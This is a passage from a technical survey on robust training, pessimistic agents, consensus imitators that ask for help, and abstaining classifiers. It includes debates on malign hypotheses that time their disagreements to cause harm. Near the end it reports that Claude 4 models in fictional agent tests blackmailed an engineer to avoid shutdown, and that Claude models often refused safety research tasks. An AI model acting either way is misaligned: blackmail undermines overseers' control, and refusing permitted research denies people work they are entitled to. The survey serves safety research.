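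When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings with held-out data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0 percent and group DRO 65.5 percent. The best method, CORAL, which makes the network's internal features have similar statistics in every domain, averaged 67.2 percent. No method beat ERM by more than one point on average, whichever way they chose the settings. ERM also beat the best published results on the four data sets where they made that comparison. They attribute this mainly to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as recoloured ones. They acknowledge that other methods might also benefit from these techniques. *ERM++* (2023) tuned ERM further and outperformed both the earlier ERM results and the specialised methods published since.

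One of the nine methods was invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had helped introduce in 2019. IRM looks for internal features for which the same final layer is best in every training domain. If the background predicts the bird better in some domains than in others, the best final layer would rely on the background more in those domains, so IRM should discard it and keep the features of the bird.

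On average, IRM scored 66.0 percent, one point below ERM. Its results on Colored MNIST suggest a reason. In this set of coloured digits, the relation between image and label changes from domain to domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used data from the test domain to choose the settings, IRM scored 70.2 percent and ERM 58.5. When they used only data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8 and ERM 52.0. Some settings of IRM improved predictions in the new domain, but accuracy in the training domains did not identify them, and a developer who has no data from the new domain faces the same difficulty.

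*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten data sets with shifts that occur in real applications. In one, which closely resembles this report's running example, the task is to tell whether tissue slides contain a tumour, with training data from some hospitals and test data from another. The table shows five of the tasks. The figures are accuracies, except for the camera-trap task, which uses a score that counts every species equally.

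| Task | What changes | ERM without the shift | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Genetic changes in cell images | New experimental batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Toxic online comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
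| Land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

At the new hospital, group DRO scored about 2 points below ERM, but the scores of identical training runs had a standard deviation of 6 to 7 points, so this difference means little. Group DRO was clearly worse for the new cameras and new batches. Of all ten data sets, only the toxic comments showed a clear gain. This task fits the theory best, because every demographic group already appears in the training data. Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy by 14 points there, but that accuracy was still 22 points below ERM's average. IRM also improved on that task, but Koh and colleagues attribute its gain to the fact that they sampled the minority groups more often when training it.

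On several of the data sets, Koh and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture that included data from the shifted distribution. These networks did well on both the original and the shifted data, so the shifted data were not simply harder. A single network could handle both, but the original training data did not provide enough information to find it.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may still have learned to recognise waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM, then replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 73.8 to 93.7 percent. For a network trained on data with no mismatched backgrounds, it rose from 38.4 to 94 percent.

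The network therefore contained the features of the birds, but its last layer, which combines features into an answer, gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the rest of the network fixed and retrained the last layer on a small set of held-out images in which every group is equally common. This amounts to logistic regression. On standard tests with spurious correlations, it could match or outperform the best earlier methods, although it is much simpler and takes far less computation. For large networks trained on ImageNet, a few minutes of retraining on one graphics processor reduced reliance on backgrounds and textures.

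Retraining the last layer on the original training data instead of held-out images gave significantly worse results. The zero-loss problem would lead us to expect this, since the network already classifies the training images correctly, whether or not it has learned anything that applies to new ones.

Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues joined an easy image, a handwritten 0 or 1, to a harder one, and trained networks to classify the harder one. When the easy digit predicted the label in 95 or 99 percent of the training data, a network with a retrained last layer could classify the harder image almost as well as a network trained on the harder images alone. When the easy digit predicted the label perfectly, retraining still worked well if the harder image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph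 of a car or truck.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but that the retrained network remains susceptible to spurious correlations, so higher worst-group accuracy does not mean that the network has stopped using them.

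### Choosing training data for language models

Language models avoid the zero-loss problem in their main training phase, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. Improving a model on one kind of text can then make it worse on another, so the minimax objective still affects the balance between them.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used this in *DoReMi*, a method for choosing how much of the training text should come from each source, such as books, web pages and Wikipedia. It has three steps:

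1. Train a small reference model on the usual mixture.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, where the score for each source is the model's loss minus the reference model's loss.
3. Average the weights that group DRO gave each source, and train a large model in the ordinary way on that mixture.

Subtracting the reference loss keeps sources that are inherently hard to predict from dominating the mixture, so the method approximates minimax regret. The small models had 280 million weights and the large one had 8 billion. Compared with the default mixture of the Pile, a public collection of text, the new mixture raised the large model's average accuracy on a set of tasks by 6.5 percentage points. The large model also reached the default mixture's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps.

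This is evidence that minimax training can find a useful mixture, but it provides no guarantee about the large model. The large model minimises an average loss, and the sources are broad collections in which dangerous requests may be very rare.

### Robust preference tuning

After the main training phase, developers often tune language models on pairs of answers, where people preferred one answer to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without training a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was before tuning. In 2025, several groups introduced robust versions of DPO that train for the worst case over distributions close to the preference data.

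*DRO-REBEL* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) builds on REBEL, a method that adjusts the probabilities of two answers so that the change reflects the difference between their rewards. The paper derives robust versions for Wasserstein balls, Kullback–Leibler balls, and balls defined by the χ² divergence, which is the average under P of (Q/P − 1)². For the Kullback–Leibler ball, training gives exponentially more weight to pairs with a higher loss. For the χ² ball, it finds a threshold and ignores pairs with a loss below it. For the Wasserstein ball, it approximates the worst case by adding a penalty when small changes to the data would change the loss a lot.

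Sahu and Wells tested three kinds of shift. In the first, they trained GPT-2 on a reward that combined scores for anger and fear, with a weight of 0.1 on anger, and then varied that weight from 0 to 1. The rewards of the ordinary methods fell steadily as the weight moved away from 0.1, while the χ² version kept a high reward throughout. In the second, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of objectives, such as honesty and safety, and tested it on five objectives, three of which were not used in training. The robust versions again did better on those three.

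In the third, Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights were tuned on one collection of prompts, with preferences from a reward model. The test data came from HH-RLHF, a different collection containing human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The table gives the percentage of test pairs for which tuning increased the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

| Method | Family | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
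|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| DPO | Wasserstein ball | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| DPO | Kullback–Leibler ball | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | None | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| REBEL | Wasserstein ball | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| REBEL | Kullback–Leibler ball | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| REBEL | χ² ball | 77.3 | 78.0 |

Every robust version improved modestly on its ordinary counterpart, by 1.3 to 3.5 points, with reported uncertainties of 1.1 to 1.6 points on each figure. The test measures the probabilities the model gives to existing answers, not the quality or safety of answers it writes itself. It also averages over one new data set instead of reporting the worst case over several.

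Sahu and Wells also investigated how large the ball should be, using simulated data from 15 groups. When the ball was just large enough to cover the sampling error in the group proportions, the error in the model's parameters shrank roughly with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it took 16 times as much data. When they shrank the radius much faster as the number of examples grew, the parameter error fell with the square root, so halving it took only 4 times as much data, but the ball usually failed to cover the sampling error. They did not try this check on a language model because the true distribution is unknown there, so coverage can't be verified.

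Even the larger radius is small compared with the shifts that concern developers. With 16,000 examples and a target coverage of 90 percent, it is about 0.0013. Raising one group's share from 5 to 20 percent, as in the earlier example with two distributions, requires a χ² divergence of 0.47, about 360 times as much. To protect against such a shift, a developer has to choose the radius from knowledge of how the system will be used, not from the size of the training sample.

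### What the gains depend on

The large improvements for image and text classifiers all relied on someone knowing the relevant groups. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and last-layer retraining needs a held-out set in which the groups are balanced. Some methods try to infer the groups, for example by training one network and giving extra weight to the examples it gets wrong. But Kirichenko and colleagues point out that all the methods they reviewed, including these, are tuned on validation data with many minority examples. Still, additional experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that group DRO can work well even when the groups are imperfectly specified.

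Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, reweight the training data without using groups. They estimate how common different inputs are in the data and give the rarer ones more weight, so that the data count as if they were spread more evenly over all the inputs of interest. But larger weights make the sample a less reliable guide to the risk, as their bound shows. In their experiments, reweighting could improve on ERM when they could estimate the training data's density reasonably well.

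Held-out data from each group can certify performance on that group, but only with enough examples. With 100 fresh examples from each of four groups, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95 percent confidence that all four measured accuracies are within about 16 percentage points of the true values. With 10,000 examples per group, the margin is 1.6 points. The same guarantee holds for every mixture of the four groups.

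The worst-case guarantee does not extend to other groups, or to the same groups under new conditions. In the satellite images that Koh and colleagues studied, accuracy differed between regions only when the test images came from later years than the training images. A developer who tested every region on images from the training years would have missed these differences.

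## Taking the worst case over hypotheses, and asking for help

Minimax training over data distributions protects only against circumstances the developer included in the family. A related approach takes the worst case over hypotheses about how the world works, or about what a trusted person would do. The system keeps every hypothesis that its observations leave plausible, and acts only in ways that are acceptable under all of them. The developer doesn't have to list the dangers, but one of the plausible hypotheses has to be true and benign. When the hypotheses differ too much, the system asks a human or declines to act.

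### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent of this kind. It starts with a list of world-models, each of which gives the probabilities of future observations and rewards for any course of action. Each model has a prior weight, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule. At every step the agent takes the models with the highest weights until their total weight exceeds a fixed fraction β. It then finds the policy that achieves

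max over policies π of [ min over plausible world-models ν of [ expected reward of π in ν ] ]

A higher β brings more models into the set and makes the agent more pessimistic.

Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so it has a mentor who can choose actions for it. At each step the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their weights, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn in that world. It lets the mentor act if that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case reward is zero.

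The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Suppose nobody has ever deleted the hospital's backups. The true world-model then has a "twin" that makes the same predictions until someone deletes the backups, after which it predicts zero reward forever. Until then, no observation can favour either model, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. While the twin is in the plausible set, deleting the backups has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either does something else or lets the mentor act.

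The remaining risk is that the twin's weight falls so low that it drops out of the set. The chance that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/c of its prior weight is at most 1/c, and the twin's weight falls in step with it. It follows that

probability that the agent is the first to cause the event ≤ (1 − β) / (prior weight of the twin)

If the twin's prior weight is one in a million, β has to be 0.99999999 to keep this probability below 1 percent. The agent doesn't need a definition of the event or have to recognise it when it occurs. The lack of a specification hinders formal verification, but this approach doesn't need one.

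The theorem assumes that the true world-model and the mentor's true policy are on the agent's lists, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The list of world-models must also include the twin. It does if it contains every model that a program can run within certain time and memory limits, and those limits leave room to detect the event. The mentor has to be trustworthy, because the theorem allows the event to happen when the mentor chooses the action.

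Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, while the probability of asking for help approaches zero. They do not bound how long either takes, and the agent is tractable only when the class of models is very simple.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

The pessimistic agent still pursues reward, so pessimism alone doesn't ensure that it behaves like its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of one half. However pessimistic the agent is, it learns to pick the better action more than half the time, which is a welcome difference in this case.

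Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, removed the reward and had the system only imitate a human demonstrator. Earlier guarantees for imitation assumed that the world restarts, for example that a driving program gets a new car after every crash. In this paper's setting the world never restarts, so a single mistake can change everything that follows.

Their imitator keeps a weighted list of models of the demonstrator. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the total weight of all models that are at least as likely as it is. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator for help.

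Suppose two models of a computer engineer are plausible:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Install a patch | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Delete the backups | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ask the engineer | | | 0.3 |

The imitator never deletes the backups on its own, because one plausible model says that the engineer wouldn't.

Cohen and colleagues tried this in a simulated travel agency with three clients, using about half a million models of the employee who chooses the clients' restaurants. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run. About 12,300 steps in each run involved a client request, so the imitator asked for help on about 4 percent of those steps.

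The main theorem concerns an event that would have had a small probability p over t steps if the demonstrator had always acted. The probability that the event happens with the imitator in charge, while the true model stays plausible throughout, is at most

t²s / ( ln( t²s / 27p ) − a much smaller correction )³

where s = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

Here w is the prior weight of the true model. The chance that this model ever drops out of the plausible set is at most α/w, and a developer has to add α/w to the bound.

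The bound goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. In the travel agency simulation, α was 10^−14, and if all the models start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10^50. For 32,768 steps, the bound is then below 1 only if p is less than about e^(−6×10^19). The theorem also uses s as the limit on the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking over the imitator's whole lifetime. The theory therefore shows that safe imitation is possible in principle, but the bounds are far too loose to explain the low number of queries and the clients' loyalty observed in the simulation.

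The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The demonstrator's true policy is on the list. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often infeasible, since a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly.
- The threshold α is well below w. The developer has to estimate w, and they can offer no general guidance on how to do so.
- The world and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. They call this fairness.

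The demonstrator must also answer whenever the imitator asks, and the imitator can only be as safe as the demonstrator.

### When the human has to answer every time

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents the imitator as a defence against mesa-optimisers. A malign hypothesis can only make the imitator ask for help, not take an action that the true hypothesis rules out. In the discussion, Christiano constructed a case in which the imitator has to ask almost every time.

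Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses about the demonstrator, one true and 999 bad, and the system has to make 1,000 decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the bad hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action and the true one predicts a different action. On each of the other 999 decisions, the right action would be catastrophic according to one bad hypothesis, a different one each time, while the true hypothesis and the other 998 bad ones all predict the right action.

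At first, 999 hypotheses agree and one disagrees, whether the decision is ordinary or dangerous. Any decision might be the dangerous one, on which the majority is wrong, so the system has to ask the human. On an ordinary decision, the answer eliminates only one hypothesis. The majority shrinks as this continues, but Michael Cohen, the proposal's author, agreed that this doesn't change the conclusion. If the dangerous decision comes late, the human has to answer nearly 1,000 questions.

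The number of questions thus grows in proportion to 1/w. Learning theorists usually hope it will grow with the logarithm of 1/w, which here would mean about 10 questions. Christiano thought the prior weight of the true model of a person was probably below 2 to the power of −100 trillion, so asking a number of questions proportional to 1/w would be infeasible.

Cohen replied that real hypotheses would not be arranged like this. Most wrong hypotheses would fail to predict even the first paragraph a person wrote, so each early answer would eliminate a large share of them. Linear growth would start only when the remaining wrong hypotheses could all predict well and their errors were deliberately timed. Christiano accepted that the logarithmic phase would last for a while, but he wanted a theorem for this step because the conclusion depends on it.

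### Bounding the weight of malign hypotheses

Kosoy sketched a solution that separates malign hypotheses from merely mistaken ones. She assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that all malign hypotheses together have a weight of at most ε. The system discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. For a choice between two actions, 0 and 1, let p₀ and p₁ be the total prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict each one. The system then follows these rules:

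1. If p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε, or if p₁ is zero, choose 0.
2. If p₁ exceeds p₀ by more than ε, or if p₀ is zero, choose 1.
3. Otherwise, ask the human and discard every hypothesis that predicted the wrong answer.

A lead of more than ε is safe because the malign hypotheses are too light to have produced it. Without them, the same action would still have won. When the system asks, the two sides are within ε of each other, so while the total surviving weight is much larger than ε, the answer removes about half of it. This can happen only about log₂(1/ε) times. After that, a weight of about ε remains, and each answer removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ. The total number of questions is roughly

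log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is 1/1,000 and δ is 1/100,000, the formula gives about 110 questions, compared with 100,000 for 1/δ. The bound doesn't help in Christiano's example, where nearly all the hypotheses are malign. There ε is about 1 and δ is 1/1,000, so the formula gives about 1,000 questions, the same as 1/δ.

The sketch also assumes that a predictor without malign hypotheses is safe, that asking never makes safe behaviour unsafe, and that the human is deterministic. Christiano agreed that the sketch settles the number of questions for a deterministic human. He expected the number to grow with the square of ε/δ for a human who sometimes acts randomly, because a malign hypothesis could then cause harm by shifting probabilities slightly.

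His main doubt was whether ε/δ is small. He assigned a significant probability to its being 2^100 or more. A model of a person might take a trillion bits to describe, and it would not be surprising if the intended model needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. There would then be about 2^100 treacherous models no longer than the intended one, because each way of filling the 100 spare bits with garbage gives another model.

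Cohen thought the treacherous model should be the longer one, since removing the part that decides when to betray would leave a shorter, honest model. Christiano answered that a part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole. For example, a short program might generate a long program and then run it. Similarly, a treacherous model could contain a reasoner that works out how the person behaves, so the model wouldn't need to contain a full description of the person.

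He also worried that comparing enough hypotheses could multiply the computation required by ε/δ, since a practical learning algorithm probably runs one hypothesis most of the time. He added that waiting for an answer might be unsafe, particularly if all the well-behaved systems stop to ask at the same moment. Kosoy was more optimistic about ε/δ, arguing that most flaws in a prior would lower the weight of the true hypothesis and the malign ones by similar amounts.

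### Demski's objections to requiring consensus

Demski calls the general method the consensus algorithm. It takes an ensemble of hypotheses, answers only when they agree, and otherwise asks for feedback and updates the ensemble. He raises five objections to the method in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*.

The least serious problem is the extra computation, since running 100 hypotheses takes 100 times as much as running one. The number a developer needs depends on how often training produces a safe model. If each run has an independent 10 percent chance, 44 runs give a 99 percent chance of at least one safe model. If the chance is 0.01 percent, the same confidence takes about 46,000 runs.

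His second objection is that the runs are probably not independent. Most of our uncertainty is about whether the training method produces safe models at all, and if it doesn't, repeating it will not help.

Third, a safe hypothesis must be in the ensemble and stay there, which requires it to predict at least about as well as its malign rivals at all times. Suppose a benign model of a person accurately predicts her opinions about flowers, and a malign one her opinions about butter. If butter becomes important in her life, the benign model could drop out through bad luck, and the remaining models could then agree on something harmful. Cohen argued that the true model could be in the ensemble because an imitator can be bigger than the person it models. Demski replied that even a very conservative count of the possible states of a brain suggests an ensemble of 10^100 hypotheses.

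Demski considers the fourth objection close to fatal. A malign hypothesis cannot choose the system's actions, but it can choose when to disagree, and so when the system asks for help. It could make a self-driving car ask in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre, or wait for a moment when the human is likely to give a bad answer. The request also affects the world, and a capable enough hypothesis might exploit that.

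Cohen replied that a hypothesis can do this only once, since the answer refutes it, and that a well-timed request carries very little information. Cohen also argued that if the human would crash the car after suddenly taking over, accurate models of that human would predict the crash too, so asking makes nothing worse. Demski objected that a person who had been driving all along might avoid a crash that the same person would not avoid if interrupted while sipping a drink. Keeping the human permanently at the wheel would remove this difference, but it would also defeat most of the purpose of an autopilot. Kosoy proposes using such a system only to help design a better one, not to drive cars.

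The fifth objection is that nobody can keep the system in a safe environment until it stops asking questions. For an ensemble of all programs up to a given length, the best bound on how long the system takes to settle on the correct program grows faster than any computable function of that length. The system asks less often over time, but its next question could always come at a bad time.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

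The requirement that some hypothesis be exactly true is a weakness of both of Cohen's systems. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, relaxes it by making each hypothesis a convex set of distributions instead of a single distribution. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. The agent chooses the policy that achieves

max over policies π of [ min over distributions P in the set of [ expected utility of π under P ] ]

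This applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, from the earlier discussion of urns, to an agent that acts repeatedly while still learning about its world.

Suppose the hospital's computer agent decides every night whether to install an update. The chance that the update fails varies between 10 and 30 percent, in a pattern too complicated for the agent to represent. A successful update is worth 1, a failed one 0, and postponing it 0.75. If a Bayesian agent's hypotheses all assume a constant chance of failure, they are all false, so guarantees that need a true hypothesis do not apply. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead use the set of all patterns that stay between 10 and 30 percent, which contains the true one. In the worst case over this set, installing the update has an expected value of 0.7, so the agent postpones it and gets 0.75 for certain. An agent that assumed a constant 20 percent chance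 of failure would expect 0.8 from installing the update, so it would install it every night, including nights when the true expected value is only 0.7.

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy describes such a hypothesis as modelling only the parts of reality that the available computing resources allow. The agent acts as if everything else will turn out as badly as the set permits. It can secure the highest minimum value if the true distribution is in the set, though that value may be low when the set leaves a lot open. The agent has no guarantee if the true distribution lies outside even the widest set. Kosoy had several ideas for a practical learning algorithm that considers many hypotheses, but said she was nowhere near a solution.

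### Classifiers that may decline to answer

Classifiers can use disagreement between hypotheses in the same way, by refusing to label an input instead of asking for help. This gives guarantees even for inputs that an adversary chooses without restriction. In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved the first such guarantee for every hypothesis class with a finite VC dimension. Their algorithm needs labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from the place of use. For a classifier trained at hospital A and used at hospital B, it works as follows:

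1. Train a classifier h in the ordinary way on labelled scans from A.
2. Search the hypothesis class for a classifier that agrees with h on A's scans but disagrees with it on many of B's.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat until no such classifier remains.

The method works because the true labelling rule is itself in the class. It agrees with h on nearly all of A's scans, so if it disagreed with h on many of B's remaining scans, the search would find it or something similar. With high probability, the result satisfies

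share of B's scans that h labels wrongly + share of A's scans that it rejects ≤ ε

where ε is about √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension and n is the number of scans from each hospital. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, this takes about 4 million scans from each, ignoring the logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this rate is unavoidable when the two distributions can differ. When they are the same, the error shrinks much faster, in proportion to d/n.

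The drawback is that there is no absolute limit on rejections at B. The share of scans rejected there is at most the share rejected at A plus the total variation distance between the hospitals, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of scans at the two hospitals. In the first section's table this distance is 0.40, because B has many more images from older scanners. If the classifier rejects 1 percent of scans at A, it may reject up to 41 percent at B. If B's scans are entirely unlike A's, it may reject all of them.

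Both abstention and the unlabelled scans are necessary. A classifier that must always answer can be wrong on anything far from its training data. If it can abstain but decides in advance what to reject, it fails if it has even one error that an adversary can find, because the adversary can submit the same input repeatedly. The unlabelled examples reveal these repeated inputs as a suspicious cluster. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that algorithms of this type are not robust to small perturbations of the input, but may at least abstain on the perturbed inputs.

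The guarantee assumes that the right label for a given scan is the same at both hospitals. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of η at both, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections together stay below the order of √η, which is 10 percent when η is 1 percent. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that rejections can fall mainly on people whom the training data left out, and say that collecting more diverse data is better in that case.

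The main obstacle for deep networks is their flexibility, which also makes Ben-David's bound vacuous for them. The algorithm could run on networks if training reliably found the best fit, and in a small experiment on handwritten letters, a version of it rejected mostly capitals, which were absent from training, and examples that an adversary had repeated. But a sufficiently thorough search would find a network that agrees with h on every scan from A and disagrees on every scan from B. The algorithm would then reject all of B's scans, which would satisfy the guarantee but make the classifier useless at B.

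### Testing the distribution before use

A developer might prefer to decide once whether a classifier is fit for hospital B. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) gives algorithms that either return a classifier or refuse to return one. If the algorithm returns a classifier, the classifier's error at B is at most ε with high probability, whatever B's distribution is. If B's inputs have the same distribution as A's, the algorithm must return a classifier with high probability. If the input distributions differ, it may refuse, even if the shift is harmless.

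Ben-David's bound could in principle serve as such a test, but all known ways of computing the distance it uses between hospitals take exponential time, even for simple classes. Klivans and colleagues instead compare moments, which are averages of products of the input variables. If all moments up to a certain degree nearly match, the average of any polynomial of that degree is nearly the same at both hospitals. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so two polynomial rules that nearly agree at A also nearly agree at B. The algorithm then fits a polynomial to A's labels and uses its sign as the classifier.

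The algorithm for halfspaces, which split the inputs with a flat boundary, also uses consensus directly. It estimates the boundary so precisely that the remaining candidates disagree only in a small region, then checks that few of B's inputs fall there.

If no classifier is perfect at both hospitals, the error guarantee includes a multiple of the λ in Ben-David's bound, and some dependence on λ is unavoidable. The efficient algorithms work for halfspaces, decision trees and small logical formulas, and assume the training inputs follow a convenient distribution such as a bell curve. None of these classes resembles a deep network on hospital scans. With 1,000 input variables, there are about 42 billion moments up to degree four. For some richer classes, such as convex sets, Klivans and colleagues prove that any algorithm of this type takes time exponential in the number of variables, far longer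 than ordinary learning.

### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

A classifier can decline to label a scan without much harm, but an agent makes decisions in sequence, and one disaster may end the sequence. Benjamin Plaut and colleagues therefore changed the objective of online learning from maximising the sum of payoffs to maximising their product. In their model, each payoff is the chance that a decision avoids catastrophe, so the product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every decision.

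The paper first proves that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking its mentor for help on a fixed share of decisions or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It then gives an algorithm whose extra risk compared with the mentor and share of decisions on which it asks both approach zero as the number of decisions grows. This second result assumes that an ordinary online learner can learn the mentor's policy when mistakes are recoverable, and that the mentor's answer for one input remains nearly as safe for similar inputs. The agent asks when it faces an input unlike those for which the mentor has endorsed the action it is considering.

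This guarantee does not require the agent to keep a list of complete models of the world, so it is closer to ordinary machine learning. But it needs a measure of how similar inputs are, and the number of questions the agent asks can grow quickly with the number of input variables. If inputs are points in a unit cube and the agent needs an answer within 0.1 of every point in each coordinate, 5 answers are enough for one variable, but ten variables take about 10 million. A deep network's internal features provide a more compact measure of similarity, but nobody can guarantee that inputs with similar features are safe to treat alike.

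Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, including Michael Cohen, use plausible theories as a guardrail for an agent that someone else has trained. Before each action, the guardrail calculates the probability of harm under every plausible theory and blocks the action if the highest probability exceeds a limit. One version uses the same rule as the imitator to decide which theories are plausible. The true probability of harm is no higher than the calculated maximum unless the true theory drops out of the set, which happens with probability at most α divided by the true theory's prior weight.

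The choice of α determines how often the guardrail refuses. Suppose three theories remain:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The weighted average is 0.0077, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 percent would allow the action if it used the average. With α = 0.05, the third theory is too unlikely to count and the bound is 0.02. With α = 0.001, it counts and the bound is 0.50. The guardrail refuses the action in both cases. A smaller α protects against more surprises, but it also lets very unlikely theories block an action.

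Unlike the pessimistic agent, the guardrail needs a definition of harm. It also needs the weights of the theories, which nobody can compute exactly for a realistic class. Training a network to estimate them might make the method practical, but the bound would then depend on the network's accuracy, including in the rare situations that matter most.

### Getting several hypotheses out of deep learning

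Deep learning normally produces one network, but developers can train several and check where their outputs differ. This check would have exposed some of the failures on shifted data that D'Amour and colleagues found, although it would miss any failure that all the networks share.

Cohen suggested keeping the runner-up hypotheses, since any learning method has to consider many hypotheses to find a good one. Demski replied that gradient descent holds only one hypothesis at a time. Earlier versions of the network from the same training run are mostly worse copies of the final one, and if the final one is malign, they probably contain the beginnings of the same problem.

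Kosoy proposed that, for each prediction, the developer train a second network to give the opposite answer, then compare how long the two networks take to train or how large their weights become. If the opposite answer is almost as easy to fit, the training data do not determine the answer. This resembles the search for a dissenting classifier in Goldwasser's algorithm, but it requires a training run for every prediction, and it replaces the weights of a Bayesian prior with a rough measure of how easily a network learns an answer. Hubinger accepted that a Bayesian model of training is relevant to the problem, but thought most of the danger comes from the ways gradient descent departs from it.

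## Which distributions belong in the family

In 2025 Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas, as agents that read emails and used software tools. The models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to a gap in the training data. Almost all the training meant to make the models harmless had consisted of chats without tools, and the behaviour it taught did not carry over well to work as an agent.

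A minimax guarantee covers only the distributions in the family and their mixtures. If the rate of catastrophes is at most 0.01 percent over the family, but 1 percent of real use falls outside it, the upper bound for all real use rises to about 1 percent, nearly all of it from the uses that the developer left out.

### Coverage and caution

Adding distributions to the family can never lower the minimax loss, because adding a number to a set cannot lower the set's maximum. Sometimes the addition does not raise the loss either. For example, Koh and colleagues found that a single network could often handle both the original and the shifted data. But if two distributions require different behaviour on the same input, no model can do well on both.

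Suppose a chatbot is asked what dose of a common painkiller is fatal. Most of the people asking are nurses, but a few intend to harm someone, and both groups use the same words, so the chatbot can only choose a single probability θ of refusing. If the loss is 1 for refusing a nurse and 10 for answering a person who intends harm, the expected loss is θ on the nurses and 10(1 − θ) on the others. If the family includes a distribution for each group, the minimax choice is θ = 10/11. The chatbot then refuses 91 percent of the nurses and still helps 9 percent of the people who intend harm.

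The result is very different if the family contains only mixes in which few people intend harm.

| Largest share who intend harm | Cost of a harmful answer | Share of requests refused | Highest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0% | 0.10 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| 100% | 10 | 91% | 0.91 |

The best policy therefore depends on how common harmful requests could become and how bad a harmful answer would be, and training determines neither. More information can remove the conflict, for instance if the chatbot can see that a request comes from a hospital account.

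Excessive caution also occurs in practice. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that two Claude models often refused to carry out safety research tasks. Each refusal looks harmless on its own, but together they slow work that could make AI systems safer.

### Deciding what counts as acceptable

The contradiction would disappear if refusing were always acceptable, because a chatbot that refused everything would behave acceptably on every distribution. But refusing is unacceptable when a parent whose child has just swallowed the painkillers needs an answer, so someone has to decide which responses are unacceptable for each distribution in the family.

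Reasonable-sounding requirements can contradict each other. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that nobody knows how to express "drive safely and comfortably" as a loss function, so developers of self-driving cars often train them to imitate human drivers. Many drivers roll through stop signs, so a car that imitates them closely will break the law, which requires a full stop.

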